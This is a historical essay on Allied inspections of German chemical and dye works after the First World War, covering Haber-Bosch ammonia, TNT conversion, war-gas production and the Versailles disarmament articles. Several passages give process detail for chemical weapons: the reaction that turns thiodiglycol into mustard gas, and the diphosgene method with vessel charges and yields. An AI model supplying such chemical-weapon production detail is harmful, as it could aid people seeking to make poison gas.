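# Allied inspection of German chemical plants after the Treaty of Versailles

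## Why a dye and fertiliser industry was a military asset

Between 1919 and 1927 the victors of the First World War sent officers and chemists into Germany's chemical factories to learn what the works had made for the German army and to keep them from making it again. The Armistice of November 1918 gave them their first access, because Allied troops then occupied the Rhineland, and most of the large works stood on the Rhine or its tributaries. The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, added a legal basis, and from 1920 an Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control (the Control Commission) supervised German disarmament on land. Chemical works were harder for inspectors to deal with than howitzers, which have no civilian use. The firms that supplied the contents of German shells during the war had made their living from dyes and fertiliser before it, and they intended to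 do so again.

German firms made about 90 per cent of the world's dyes in 1913, according to Meinzer (1998), in *“Productive Collateral” or “Economic Sense?”*. The three biggest were the Badische Anilin- und Soda-Fabrik (BASF) at Ludwigshafen, Bayer at Leverkusen and Hoechst near Frankfurt. Dyes brought in more than 80 per cent of BASF's sales revenue that year. Its managers disliked relying so heavily on one product, and since about 1900 they had sought a way into nitrogen fertiliser, a market almost ten times as large. They found one just before the war, by making ammonia. Ammonia and dyes each had a military use, though by different chemical routes.

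### Ammonia, fertiliser and explosives

Crops and explosives both need nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but neither plants nor explosives makers can use it until it has been "fixed", or combined with another element. According to Travis (2015), *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, natural deposits of saltpetre (sodium nitrate) in Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's fixed nitrogen fertiliser before 1914, and Germany was the main importer. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald saw in 1903 that an enemy could leave a great power almost incapable of fighting by closing Chile's few harbours.

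The Haber-Bosch process ended Germany's dependence on Chilean nitrate. Fritz Haber, a physical chemist at Karlsruhe, showed in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine continuously to form ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃) at high pressure over a catalyst, a substance that speeds a reaction without being used up. Carl Bosch of BASF then scaled up the bench-top apparatus to a factory, solving engineering problems that Allied chemists failed to solve during the war.

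The works can then combine its ammonia with sulphuric acid to make ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser. Alternatively, it can pass the ammonia with air over a different catalyst to make nitric oxide, which takes up more oxygen to become nitrogen dioxide. Water absorbs the dioxide to form dilute nitric acid. The overall reaction is NH₃ + 2O₂ → HNO₃ + H₂O. Explosives makers need concentrated acid, so a further plant has to remove the water. They then use the acid to add nitrogen-bearing groups to hydrocarbons from coal tar. One of these hydrocarbons, toluene, yields TNT, the most common filling for high-explosive shells in the war.

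A thousand tons of ammonia can make at most about 3,900 tons of ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser, or about 3,700 tons of nitric acid, because two molecules of ammonia (34 units of weight) make one of ammonium sulphate (132), while one molecule of ammonia (17) makes one of nitric acid (63). A real works makes less because it loses some at every step. Travis cites an account in which BASF turned 600 tons of ammonia a month into 3,000 tons of ammonium sulphate in 1913. That cannot be right, since 600 tons yield at most about 2,330. Perhaps the 600 tons were nitrogen, which would give about 2,800.

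Ammonia used to make explosives could not also be used for fertiliser, and in wartime farmers went short. In September 1916, as the army was asking for more nitrogen, officials in Berlin estimated that agriculture needed 50,000 tons a year but expected to supply only 30,000 (Travis, *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, 2015).

### Seven months at Oppau

BASF opened its ammonia works at Oppau, just north of Ludwigshafen, on 9 September 1913. The works made 20 tons a day at first and soon 30, all of it for fertiliser. Germany consumed about 222,500 tons of nitrogen that year. Chilean saltpetre supplied 116,000 tons of this and BASF's new process 4,000. Nobody had made plans to use Oppau in a war, and late in August 1914 Bosch was still telling Haber that he expected no significant expansion in the near future.

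After the German advance failed on the Marne, the army faced a long war with a short supply of saltpetre. The more than 20,000 tons it captured at Antwerp roughly equalled what the explosives makers needed for November alone. On 1 October the chemist Emil Fischer, reporting to the War Ministry's raw materials office, recommended using the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale and converting the ammonia to nitric acid by a method that was far from perfect. That month Bosch promised that an enlarged plant would meet the army's needs by about March or April 1915. BASF's *Who we are* calls this the "Saltpeter Promise". On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, which ended any hope of further shipments from Chile. BASF and the government settled a contract in January 1915 with a state subsidy of six million marks, and in May BASF began producing concentrated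 nitric acid.

Production began about seven months after the promise and about four months after the contract. This is the best-documented case of how long a civilian works needs to begin military production on a useful scale, which may be called its conversion time. The figure needs two qualifications, one suggesting a shorter time and the other a longer one.

By October 1914, BASF already had research to build on. Its chemists had been studying the oxidation of ammonia since 1912 or 1913, and in July 1914, weeks before the war, Alwin Mittasch and a colleague had found a catalyst based on iron oxide. Without it the firm would have needed platinum, which came mainly from Russia. Travis credits the discovery with enabling Bosch to give his guarantee. A works with an equally good ammonia plant but no such research would have taken longer, though how much longer is unknown.

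The first acid, made in May 1915, did not solve Germany's nitrogen problem. Oppau reached 80 tons of ammonia a day only in January 1916. That September, according to army command figures reproduced in Travis's book, Germany was getting 8,000 tons of ammonia a month from coke ovens, 5,000 from Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide works, which fixed nitrogen by a different process in electric furnaces. Oppau was therefore supplying about 28 per cent of the total two years into the war.

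Brigadier-General Harold Hartley, an Oxford chemist who led a British mission to the factories in February 1919, called the Haber process the key to Germany's production of explosives and thought that Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916 without it. Herbert Levinstein, a British dye manufacturer, said that Germany would have collapsed after the Marne without the Haber plant at Oppau. Travis considers such claims exaggerated, and the September 1916 figures support him for the first two years of the war. Closing Oppau in 1915 would have hurt the German munitions programme but not ended it.

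The German government and BASF agreed in April 1916 to build a second ammonia works, larger than the one at Oppau, at Leuna in central Germany, out of easy reach of French bombers. Construction began on 19 May 1916, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left on 27 April 1917. In the last stage of the war Oppau made 250 tons a day and Leuna made 400. Together they could produce about 19,500 tons a month, more than all German sources combined had produced in September 1916. Travis cites an estimate that Germany could produce 500,000 tons of nitrogen products a year in peacetime, 60 per cent of it from the Haber-Bosch works.

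Even so, ammonia output is a poor measure of explosives output. In 1918 BASF made 140 tons of nitric acid a day and Hoechst made 375. By the ratio given earlier, those 515 tons would have used about 140 tons of ammonia, little more than a fifth of what Oppau and Leuna made, and some of Hoechst's ammonia came from cyanamide instead. The full military share was certainly higher, since other firms also made acid and the army used ammonium nitrate to stretch its supply of TNT. But to work out how much explosive Germany could make, an inspector would have had to count the oxidation and concentration plants as well as the ammonia works. Nitric acid also has peaceful uses, in fertiliser and dyes.

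### Dyes, explosives and gas

Dye works resembled munitions works more closely than fertiliser works did. Dye chemists start from the same coal-tar hydrocarbons as explosives makers and treat many of them with the same acids, so the dye firms already owned nitrating plant and stocks of strong acid to feed it. Victor Lefebure, a British gas officer who surveyed the Rhine factories after the Armistice, reports in *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1923) that Bayer converted standard dye-making plant at Leverkusen into a TNT unit in six weeks, with an output of 250 tons a month. One such unit could meet only a small part of the army's requirement of 12,000 tons of explosives a month or more. The industry was formidable because the dye firms together had so many vessels of this kind.

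Dye making had even more in common with the production of poison gas. Factories made dyes in stages, and the compounds between raw material and finished dye are called intermediates. Some war gases were chemically similar to intermediates that the firms sold or used every day, and a few were almost identical to them. Dyes and gases both required similar closed vessels that could hold corrosive and poisonous materials, and people used to working with them. Hoechst alone employed 307 academically trained chemists and 74 engineers in 1912. Chlorine, the gas that German troops released near Ypres on 22 April 1915, was already an established product. BASF had learned to liquefy it in 1888 for storage and transport in steel cylinders, and the dye factories supplied the liquid chlorine for the attack.

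German officials needed little new organisation to exploit these resources. In 1916 the main dye firms had joined in a combine known as the I.G. (*Interessengemeinschaft*, community of interests). Hartley's mission learned that when the government wanted a new gas, it called the firms to a conference in Berlin and divided the stages of manufacture among them to use the plant they already had. Lefebure puts the combine's average output of gas at 3,000 tons a month or more. After German forces introduced mustard gas in the summer of 1917, Allied commanders pressed for their own supply but waited nearly a year for it. Their chemists had only to copy a known substance, but the Allies lacked an industry used to making such things.

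Lefebure joined the British Dyestuffs Corporation in 1919, and his American publisher, the Chemical Foundation, lobbied for a protected dye industry in the United States, so a reader could fairly suspect him of finding a danger that suited his employer. Official statements supported him on the main point. In November 1920 Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War, was asked in the House of Commons whether Hartley's commission had clearly established a close connection between dyes and toxic substances, and he answered that it had (Hansard, 1920). *Home of Poison Gas*, a Press Association cable of April 1921, summarised the mission's report in similar terms, stating that many of the substances were difficult to prepare and that only the dye factories could have produced them quickly. These sources are not independent, because Churchill's answer, the cable and a good part of Lefebure's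 chapter all draw on the same mission. What the factories did is better evidence. Carl Duisberg, the head of Bayer, was testing dye intermediates in shells for the high command by the autumn of 1914, long before anyone had built a plant for the purpose.

According to Travis's book, bombardment with gas shells hardly affected the outcome of the war, despite the suffering it caused. The Allied officers who wrote the disarmament terms were more concerned with the opening weeks of a future war, when one side might have large amounts of gas and the other none.

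### Latent war potential

The Allies were worried about what can be called latent war potential, meaning civilian plant, staff and knowledge that could be turned to making weapons. Marshal Foch, the Allied commander-in-chief in 1918, described it in his preface to Lefebure's book as peacetime manufacture that "a simple modification in reactions can transform into war products". That description fits the TNT unit at Leverkusen reasonably well, but it is misleading for Oppau, where the modification required seven months, a state subsidy and a new catalyst. Much of the later trouble over inspection arose because officials applied one idea to three rather different kinds of capacity.

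Plants built solely for military use were the simplest case. During the war Bayer put up explosives plants with no peacetime use. Meinzer notes that there was no dispute about destroying these, and the firms dismantled them while an Allied military commission watched. There was little need to inspect some other wartime plant. Hoechst had built much of its nitric acid equipment in haste, and it cost more to run than peacetime customers would pay, so the firm shut down a large part of it once the fighting stopped.

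Convertible plant is equipment that a works uses for civilian production and could use for war. Examples include Oppau and the dye-makers' nitrating vessels. An Allied government could not remove this capacity without also removing the fertiliser or dye production. An inspector would learn little by looking at the plant, because on an ordinary working day it really was making fertiliser. He could try to estimate the conversion time, which in the German cases ranged from six weeks for a single unit in a dye works to seven months for nitric acid at Oppau. Leuna took eleven months, but it was a new ammonia works, built from bare ground by a firm that had already built one.

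That last condition points to knowledge, meaning both what a firm has on paper and what its chemists and engineers can do. Britain set up a committee on nitrogen products in June 1916 and took a particular interest in the Haber-Bosch process, but could not work out how to cope with its severe operating conditions. The general principle was public, since Haber had published on it before the war. BASF's advantage was the experience its staff had gained over several years of burst tubes and redesigned converters. Unlike a surrendered converter, this knowledge stays with a firm even after it hands over its drawings, because it still employs the engineers who drew them.

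## The first Allied visits to the Rhine factories, early 1919

Less than three months after the Armistice, Allied chemists were in the Rhineland questioning the men who had made Germany's war gases. James Norris, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took part as a lieutenant colonel in the American army's Chemical Warfare Service and described the visits in detail in *The Manufacture of War Gases in Germany* (1919). He thought the Germans mostly told the truth, and his opinion deserves some weight because he disliked them and arrived determined to get as much out of them as he could.

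### The order to answer

As soon as the fighting stopped, the Allied chemical warfare services asked their governments about investigating the factories in occupied territory. The Allies decided to study only war products and ordered the Germans to supply complete details of how they had made war gases, gas-mask materials, explosives and propellants.

No treaty yet obliged Germany to disclose any of this, and the order rested on military occupation alone. A firm that refused to answer had a good deal to lose, because British and French officers controlled all the large factories in their zones and could close any of them at will. The British also controlled the raw materials entering their zone and the products leaving it. When Norris saw Bayer's works at Leverkusen, it was making only a small part of its normal output and had about 7,000 people on its books, compared with the usual 9,000.

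The managers had reasons to get on with the occupiers that inspectors could not have counted on in a calm, unoccupied country. Several told the Americans that the occupation was the best thing that could have happened, because workers across the Rhine were refusing to work and demanding unheard-of pay. One director had reportedly escaped from his employees by river at night and returned with the British army. Others hoped to win back their American customers.

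The Allies' power to compel answers also stopped at the edge of the occupied zone. The ammonia works at Leuna lay well outside it, as did some of the factories that had made gas. Norris got no information about gas production at any works he did not visit.

### The party and its route

Brigadier-General Hartley ran the investigation from Cologne, where at least 25 chemists from Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and the United States lived together for ten days. The Americans had left Paris on 30 January. Norris and Major T. W. Sill studied gases and gas masks. Four officers of the Ordnance Department covered explosives and propellants, and Major Frederick Keyes joined them to examine the ammonia plant at Oppau.

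On 11 February the Americans went on to their own army's zone around Coblenz, which had only a few inorganic chemical plants and had made no gas. They then moved to Mainz, where the French General l'Heure had arranged a similar programme. They had half a day at Kalle in Biebrich, about three-quarters of a day at Hoechst, and less than two days for the whole of BASF's works at Ludwigshafen and Oppau, which employed some 15,000 workmen. The British and French had placed chemists in the works in their zones to watch operations day by day, so they could learn a good deal more than the Americans.

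### Questioning and search

At Leverkusen the inspectors began with a general tour. The director gave them a plan of the works and explained what his staff did in each building. The whole party saw only the more interesting buildings, but a committee later went through every building to check the director's statements and look for war production he had not mentioned.

The inspectors split into groups for the detailed work. The director supplied a list of products, and the group on war gases then called in the chemist for each one, as the firms had put one chemist in full-time charge of each gas. He described his method and apparatus and gave figures for output and raw materials. Any member of the group could question him, and stenographers took down his answers. The group then went to the plant, heard the process explained again and sketched the main equipment, so a chemist who wanted to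 mislead them had to repeat the same false account beside the apparatus.

The inspectors also told the Germans at the start that they wanted facts about war products and promised not to pry into secrets of commercial value in peacetime. They would enter every building, but the staff could decline any detailed question whose answer would reveal such a secret. Norris thought this reassurance did much to establish a "more or less cordial" relationship.

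The promise limited what the inspectors could learn, because war products and commercial products shared their early stages. Hoechst made a gas called ethyldichlorarsine from an arsenic compound that BASF supplied, and BASF made that compound with ethyl chloride. Ethyl chloride had important peacetime uses, so the inspectors did not get a description of how BASF prepared it. Bayer likewise gave only an outline of its process for synthetic rubber, which had gone into tyres during the war. The inspectors thus learned most about the last, purely military steps and less about the civilian chemistry that had allowed the firms to add those steps quickly. That chemistry was the larger part of Germany's war potential. The promise probably still served the inspectors' immediate purpose, because only the chemists at BASF and Hoechst could describe how they had turned ethyl chloride into a war gas,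 while a competent chemist could find out elsewhere how to make ethyl chloride itself.

### Checking the answers

Most of the production books were missing by the time the Allied armies arrived. The inspectors checked the output figures by estimating what the apparatus could normally produce, based on its size and their knowledge of the process. Norris prints no such calculation, but his technical notes contain enough information to attempt one for diphosgene, a lung-damaging liquid used in shells.

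Bayer made diphosgene by bubbling chlorine through methyl formate under bright lamps. Each of its 33 vessels took a charge of 1,500 to 2,000 litres of methyl formate and needed 8 to 14 days to finish. A litre of methyl formate weighs about 0.97 kg, and 60 kg can yield at most 198 kg of diphosgene, so one charge could yield at most 4.8 to 6.4 tons, depending on its size. If all 33 vessels ran without a break, they would make 340 to 790 tons in 30 days. Bayer's figure of 300 tons a month is believable for a plant that lost some product at each stage and sometimes had a third of its workers off sick.

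The calculation would have ruled out a claim of 1,000 tons, but it could not have distinguished 300 tons from 400. It also could not have revealed that a firm had understated its output, since the firm could say that some of the vessels had stood idle. Norris admitted that the inspectors had no adequate way to check production figures and considered them of secondary interest.

Descriptions of processes were easier to test, because Norris had seen nearly all the gases made in American laboratories. He wrote that the chemists seldom gave false information, and that when one did, the inspectors told him where his account was wrong and why. One firm made ethylene, the first stage in making mustard gas, by passing alcohol vapour over a hot catalyst, and its chemist gave a false account of how to prepare the catalyst. The Americans had studied the same reaction at home and corrected him, and when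 they reached the plant he confessed and described his experiments at length. Such checks work only when the inspector already knows most of the answer, and the Allies knew far less about ammonia synthesis.

The inspectors could also have compared one firm's figures with another's. BASF turned ethylene into a liquid called thiodiglycol, and Bayer treated this with hydrochloric acid gas to make mustard gas:

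(HOCH₂CH₂)₂S + 2HCl → (ClCH₂CH₂)₂S + 2H₂O

It takes 122 tons of thiodiglycol to make 159 tons of mustard gas. Bayer's total of 4,800 tons would therefore have required about 3,700 tons of thiodiglycol, or somewhat more after losses. BASF reported making 7,026 tons, a difference Norris does not mention. If both figures are right, more than 40 per cent of BASF's output did not go to Leverkusen and was either stored or sent to another mustard gas factory.

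He might have learned little more by asking, because the staff at every works said they did not know where their materials came from or where their products went. Berlin told them to send each consignment to a railway station some distance away, and someone else forwarded it from there. Norris concluded that BASF and Bayer were each unaware of the other's part in making mustard gas. That is hard to reconcile with the Berlin conferences that Hartley's mission had learned of. Perhaps the directors knew more than the chemists in the plant. But claiming ignorance was also convenient, and the inspectors had no way to check whether the claim was true.

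### What the works had made

The table gives the largest items in Norris's list of gases from the works the party visited. The list is incomplete, and some of the phosgene went into other gases, so the totals should not be added.

| Gas | Works | Production began | Average tons a month | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | BASF, Ludwigshafen | Before the war | 288 | 10,682 |
| Diphosgene | Bayer, Leverkusen | June 1915 | 300 | 12,000 |
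| Diphosgene | Hoechst | September 1916 | 139 | 3,616 |
| Chloropicrin | Bayer, Leverkusen | Summer 1916 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Diphenylchlorarsine | Hoechst | May 1917 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Mustard gas | Bayer, Leverkusen | July 1917 | 300 | 4,800 |

Norris printed the three Bayer totals in brackets. They are probably estimates, because each is a round monthly rate multiplied by months of production (for mustard gas, 300 tons a month for 16 months). BASF's total for phosgene and Hoechst's for diphosgene look more like figures from records.

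Inspectors at these works could tell military from civilian use of the same technology more easily for some gases than for others. Bayer made mustard gas in vessels that stood in separate ventilated cubicles with glass inspection windows, which no visitor could have overlooked, but the vessels were a standard type that the firm used for many other operations. Diphenylchlorarsine, which caused violent sneezing, needed no specially designed apparatus, and Hoechst used an ordinary type of wooden tank for one of its early stages. Bayer had made phosgene before the war and was making it again for dyes. The wartime plant was intact and could produce about 30 tons a month.

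Norris was struck most by how little was new. The Germans, he wrote, "did not invent a new gas for use in war". They had chosen skilfully among known compounds and generally made them by published methods. Their route to mustard gas was slow and expensive, and British and American chemists had found simpler ones. Carl Duisberg told him that Bayer's chemists had worked out the Allied method from a by-product in an unexploded shell, and that a large plant to use it was almost finished when the war ended. Norris's judgement covers only the gases that reached the front, since visits to Rhineland factories could not show what German laboratories had tested and held back. His information on gas masks was also incomplete. The filling machines and test apparatus had disappeared from the room where Bayer packed the masks, and he suspected that the method he learned for treating mask charcoal was not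 the one used to make the Germans' best material.

Norris concluded that the information about gases had little military value and that Americans had nothing to fear from German chemical industry if they were protected from unfair methods. The British mission saw the same works and was more worried. According to the Press Association's summary of its report, the mission found German technical practice not markedly better than British, but warned that Germany now had a larger chemical industry than before the war. Norris was looking for novelty, but the speed and scale of production, which concerned the British, mattered more for disarmament because a country that can quickly make large amounts of a known gas has no need to invent another. The title and dates of a Ministry of Munitions file in The National Archives, *Regulation of German capacity for production of explosives and poison gas*,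 suggest that officials in London were already considering how to limit that capacity by the end of February 1919.

### British manufacturers and Hartley's report

British chemical firms wanted to see the German works too. About three months after the visits, in a House of Commons exchange recorded in Hansard, the MP Sir Kingsley Wood complained that French and American manufacturers had inspected the works but no properly representative party of British manufacturers had. Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland of the Department of Overseas Trade replied that the Ministry of Munitions had arranged four missions representing British industries. The chemical mission had returned and reported on poison gas, but not yet on other matters.

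His own department was organising a second chemical party, to study German manufacture "from a commercial point of view". The army had said it could hardly manage more than six or eight visitors at a time, but the manufacturers' association would not accept fewer than twenty places. The Governor of Cologne had at last agreed to receive up to twenty at seven days' notice.

Wood's comparison was doubtful for the Americans, since Norris names only army officers in their party. Steel-Maitland's answer is more revealing, given what Hartley's inspectors had promised at Leverkusen. They had entered every building there after promising to leave commercial secrets alone, yet within a few months the British government was arranging for Bayer's competitors to visit the same zone with the same army's help. The promise did not bind the second party, but German managers had little reason to care about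 that distinction. Between January and May 1920, officials were also considering whether to share the findings of the first party, the chemical mission, with the Association of British Chemical Manufacturers, according to the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Chemicals (Including Gas)*.

Hartley's report then became part of an argument about dye imports. On 25 November 1920, according to Hansard, an MP named Doyle asked Winston Churchill to publish its full introduction, so that the public could see how much the German armies had owed to the dye industry. Churchill said he would consider it. The government was about to introduce a bill banning imports of dyes and their intermediates except under licence, and Doyle linked his request to the public interest in building up a British dye industry.

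The bill had its second reading twelve days later. Sir Robert Horne, the President of the Board of Trade, opened by appealing to the needs of the textile industry, according to Hansard (1920). Before the war the industry had depended on about £2 million worth of imported dyes a year, roughly nine-tenths of them German. Other MPs suspected a military motive and asked that day whether the object was to have plant ready for making poison gas. The War Office replied that most dye plant could be converted to munitions "with very little difficulty or delay" (Hansard, 1920). Its spokesman would not say whether gas was the main reason for the bill.

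By April 1921, newspapers had reported the mission's conclusions, including its advice that Britain's organic chemical industry needed considerable assistance before it could withstand German competition. The mission had been sent to examine munitions production, so this advice gave opponents of the bill some reason to suspect that the mission's members were concerned with more than gas. But the British report's account of the factories is supported by Norris, who also described dye firms making war gases in their usual kind of equipment. He had no stake in British import policy and thought the German threat exaggerated.

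## What the treaty demanded of the German chemical industry

In February 1919 Hartley's inspectors promised the Rhine firms that they would leave peacetime trade secrets alone. On 28 April, with the peace terms almost finished, the British government proposed that Germany hand over many of those secrets. President Woodrow Wilson objected, and only a single sentence survived, Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles, which obliged Germany to disclose how it had made its wartime explosives and gases. Other articles dealt with arms factories, their equipment and the manufacture of gas, and eight more created commissions to supervise the work. None of these articles mentioned dyes, fertiliser or ammonia.

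### From possession to disclosure

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reproduces the British drafts from a 1968 history by F. J. Brown. The April proposal would have required Germany to "put the Allies in effective possession of all chemical processes" that it had used during the war to produce substances from which war products "were or can be made". Germany would have had to hand over plant drawings, manufacturing instructions and research reports.

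The words "can be made" extended the demand far into civilian chemistry. BASF had withheld its method for making ethyl chloride from the February inspectors, but the British proposal would have required the company to explain it. The proposal would also have covered chlorine, ammonia and many dye intermediates, including some that nobody had ever turned into a weapon.

Wilson thought the proposal very unfair and suspected the Europeans of using the peace negotiations for economic gain. The British then wrote a new draft, which required Germany to disclose "the nature and mode of manufacture" of the explosives, toxic substances and similar preparations it had used in the war or prepared for use. The disclosure had to include "the synthetic and nitric acids" used in explosives, which presumably meant nitric acid made from synthetic ammonia. The draft also gave Allied governments the right to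 inspect all the plants concerned and to receive full details of the processes.

Zanders considers the new conditions just as demanding as the old. They were narrower in one respect, however, because they no longer covered dye intermediates that could have been made into war gas but never had been. Article 172 kept the opening of the redraft almost word for word and added a three-month deadline. It left out the acids, the inspections and the full particulars.

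The table shows how the three wordings apply to four substances that German chemical plants made during the war. A German and an Allied lawyer could reasonably have disagreed about the doubtful entries.

| Substance | Proposal of 28 April | Revised British draft | Article 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Covered | Covered, with inspection | Covered |
| Nitric acid for explosives | Covered | Covered by name, with inspection | Doubtful |
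| Ammonia | Covered, as a source of nitric acid | Probably covered, as a stage in making the acid | Unlikely |
| Ethyl chloride | Covered, as a source of a war gas | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Nitric acid was the most important loss, because the Allies had struck out the words that would have clearly covered it. An Allied lawyer could still call it a "like chemical preparation", but it is neither an explosive nor a war gas. The Allies had an even weaker case for demanding the ammonia process, over which Bosch was soon bargaining with France.

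Zanders finds it unsurprising that the inspection right disappeared, because France had doubted during the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant that anyone could verify arms reductions effectively. That explanation is incomplete because, by his own account, France also wanted international oversight of national arms production, which Britain and the United States rejected. France therefore had little reason to oppose visits to Ludwigshafen, where its own officers were already posted. Wilson's dislike of the whole scheme is a simpler explanation, though Zanders does not establish who removed the inspection right.

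The Allies seem to have settled the text very quickly. The Office of the Historian's *Armament, munitions and material*, an annotated text of the treaty from the US State Department, gives the wording of 7 May, when Germany received the draft terms, for several articles that the Allies later changed. It gives no earlier wording for Article 172. If that means the article did not change, the Allies went from demanding possession to demanding only disclosure in nine days. They had come late to disarmament in general. Tanner (1992) argues that disarming Germany was never an Allied war objective and resulted from British electoral politics.

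### Security and commerce

The British argued that German firms held a virtual world monopoly, and that if they kept it Germany could restore its gas programme at short notice. Bayer's rapid conversion of dye plant to TNT production made this believable. But a firm that disclosed a process would still have it, since Bayer's chemists would still have known how to make mustard gas after handing over the drawings.

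Disclosure could nevertheless improve Allied security in two ways. Inspectors would know what to look for, and Allied firms would find it easier to make the same substances, so that Germany would not again be the only country able to produce them quickly. But a factory kept idle for the next war would soon lose its skilled staff, so Allied firms would have to use German methods to make dyes and drugs, and sell them in competition with Germany. Anyone who took the British security argument seriously therefore had to favour a commercial transfer as well, which makes it hard to tell from the proposal alone whether the motive was security or commercial gain.

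The American lobbying is easier to judge because Zanders quotes a telegram from Francis Garvan, who administered seized enemy property as Alien Property Custodian and later became president of the Chemical Foundation. Garvan wanted someone to explain the Foundation's position to Wilson, and he gave six reasons for it: defence against a future German offensive using explosives, gas and germs; the "five hundred millions invested in the dye industry itself"; the textile, paint and varnish makers who depended on that industry; German espionage through dye agents; the general development of chemistry; and the future of chemical medicine. Two of these, defence and espionage, concerned security.

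Wilson also knew that the leading American chemical manufacturers had shown little interest in making gas during the war. They considered it too specialised, and it paid less than other war work. The army had to give contracts to lesser firms, and none of their plants seems to have started before the Armistice. At the end of 1917 the army began building its own arsenal at Edgewood, Maryland, which was fully working by the summer of 1918. According to Zanders, this record persuaded Wilson that the manufacturers were seeking a commercial advantage when they appealed to national security.

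It was reasonable evidence about their motives, but mixed evidence about the danger itself. American private firms had failed to do what the German dye firms did easily, which supports the British argument. But Zanders cites an estimate that the United States was making four times as much gas as Germany by the end of the war. A rich country could evidently do without a German-style dye industry if it had most of a year to build an arsenal. The dye industry gave Germany a head start, and how much that mattered depended on how quickly the next war would be decided.

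Zanders writes that the Allies sought German industrial knowledge "under the guise of national security interests". His evidence fits the Chemical Foundation better than the British government. Neither Wilson's suspicion nor the commercial value of the processes establishes why London made the proposal. The Ministry of Munitions file on German capacity predated the proposal by two months, so the military concern was probably genuine, but officials were also helping British manufacturers visit the same factories that spring. Soldiers and trade lobbyists continued to use each other's arguments. When the Chemical Foundation published Lefebure's book in 1923, it included Foch's preface and an introduction by Field-Marshal Sir Henry Wilson, listed on the title page as Chief of the Imperial General Staff.

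Reparations gave the Allies a second, openly economic claim on the dye works. Invention & Technology, an American history magazine, recounts that Germany had to make part of its payments in coal products, "dyestuffs and other chemical products". American textile manufacturers liked the idea, but the American chemical industry, which wanted to sell more of its own dyes, did not. Germany could deliver dyes only if the factories stayed open, so the Allies had an interest in keeping the industry running, even though some of them wished to restrain it.

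### Four articles on factories and gas

The treaty came into force on 10 January 1920. Article 168 allowed Germany to make arms, munitions or "any war material" only in factories whose location the Allies had approved, and it let the Allies restrict the number of these factories. By 10 April, Germany had to close every other establishment that manufactured, prepared, stored or designed such material.

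The article's order to close arms "establishments" was clear enough for a gun factory, but Bayer's Leverkusen works had made TNT, mustard gas and dyes on one site. If the whole works was an "establishment", the article would have shut down dye production along with munitions. If each building was one, Bayer could have closed the gas plant and kept similar vessels next door. The Allies also did not define war material. Shells obviously qualified, but nitric acid, toluene and ammonia could be used in either shells or civilian products.

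Article 8 of the League Covenant, which formed the first part of the treaty, committed members to exchange information about industries "adaptable to war-like purposes", in the text reprinted as Coordinamento Adriatico's *Trattato di Versailles* (1919). That description would have fitted Ludwigshafen very well, but the phrase does not appear in Articles 168 to 172, and Germany did not join the League until September 1926.

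Article 169 required Germany to surrender its surplus arms and war material for destruction by 10 March 1920, together with "any special plant intended for the manufacture of military material". It could keep whatever the Allies recognised as necessary to equip its reduced army.

Whether equipment counted as special plant depended on the word "intended", but the drafters did not specify whose intention counted or at what date. BASF had built its nitric acid plant at Oppau under a wartime contract with a state subsidy, so by original purpose it was special plant, but by 1919 the firm could say that it intended the acid for fertiliser. Leuna was a harder case, because the government and BASF had agreed during the war to build the entire works. Bayer's mustard gas vessels posed the opposite problem, since the firm had undoubtedly installed them for gas but could immediately use them for something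 else.

The Allies had to work out much of the treaty's meaning later. In February 1920 the peace conference invited the Reparation Commission to sell war material that was due for destruction. The Reparation Commission asked the Control Commission to identify material that could serve "manufactures of a purely industrial character", so that it could be sold for non-military use. That May, the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that settled disputes over carrying out the treaty, issued an interpretation of Article 169. The Conference did not classify German material until 1 June 1922, more than two years after the deadline for surrendering it. The German government also relied on a list, naming 52 items in its December 1920 law on trade in war material, which Article 170 prohibited.

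Article 171 prohibited Germany from making or importing "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials or devices. It extended the ban to materials "specially intended" for making, storing or using them. Zanders sees this as the earliest version of the three-part definition in modern treaties, which covers the chemical agent, the means of delivering it and the associated equipment. Article 171 does not mention possession, although Zanders describes Articles 171 and 172 as an unqualified ban on possession, manufacture and importation. Existing stocks of gas shells fell under Article 169, which required Germany to surrender munitions.

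Nobody could have applied the ban literally. Ammonia is a poisonous gas, so a literal reading would have closed Oppau as a fertiliser works. Phosgene had killed soldiers, but Bayer needed it for dyes and was making it again in early 1919. Inspectors therefore had to read the first sentence of the article as banning only gas meant for war, though it did not state that condition. Phosgene from the same apparatus would then be lawful or unlawful depending on where the firm sent it. This made control difficult. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee on noxious gases concluded that regulating production was impossible because most toxic compounds had essential industrial or commercial uses.

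The ban on manufacture also applied only to Germany, although the article began by treating the use of gas as already prohibited. According to Hansard (1920), an MP asked that November how the government could reconcile this with a War Office committee to promote chemical warfare. Another MP, Hogge, asked whether the Cabinet had approved developing the offensive as well as the defensive side of chemical warfare "to the utmost extent". The preamble to the disarmament clauses had presented German disarmament as a step towards limiting the arms of all nations.

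Article 172 required the disclosure that Britain and Wilson had argued over, also by 10 April 1920. It went further than the February visits because it covered all of Germany and included substances that Germany had prepared for war but never used. Norris had been able to learn little about those substances from factories that made the gases in service. But the article required only a single statement about the past. If a German chemist found a cheaper way to make mustard gas in 1921, Article 172 did not oblige his government to report it.

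### What the commissions could do

Articles 203 to 210 created three commissions, for military, naval and air disarmament. The military one, the Control Commission, was mainly responsible for the chemical works. Its members could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable, according to the text in the Office of the Historian's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The German government had to provide facilities, labour and a qualified representative to obtain documents for them. It also had to pay for the Control Commission, which eventually cost 21.8 million gold marks.

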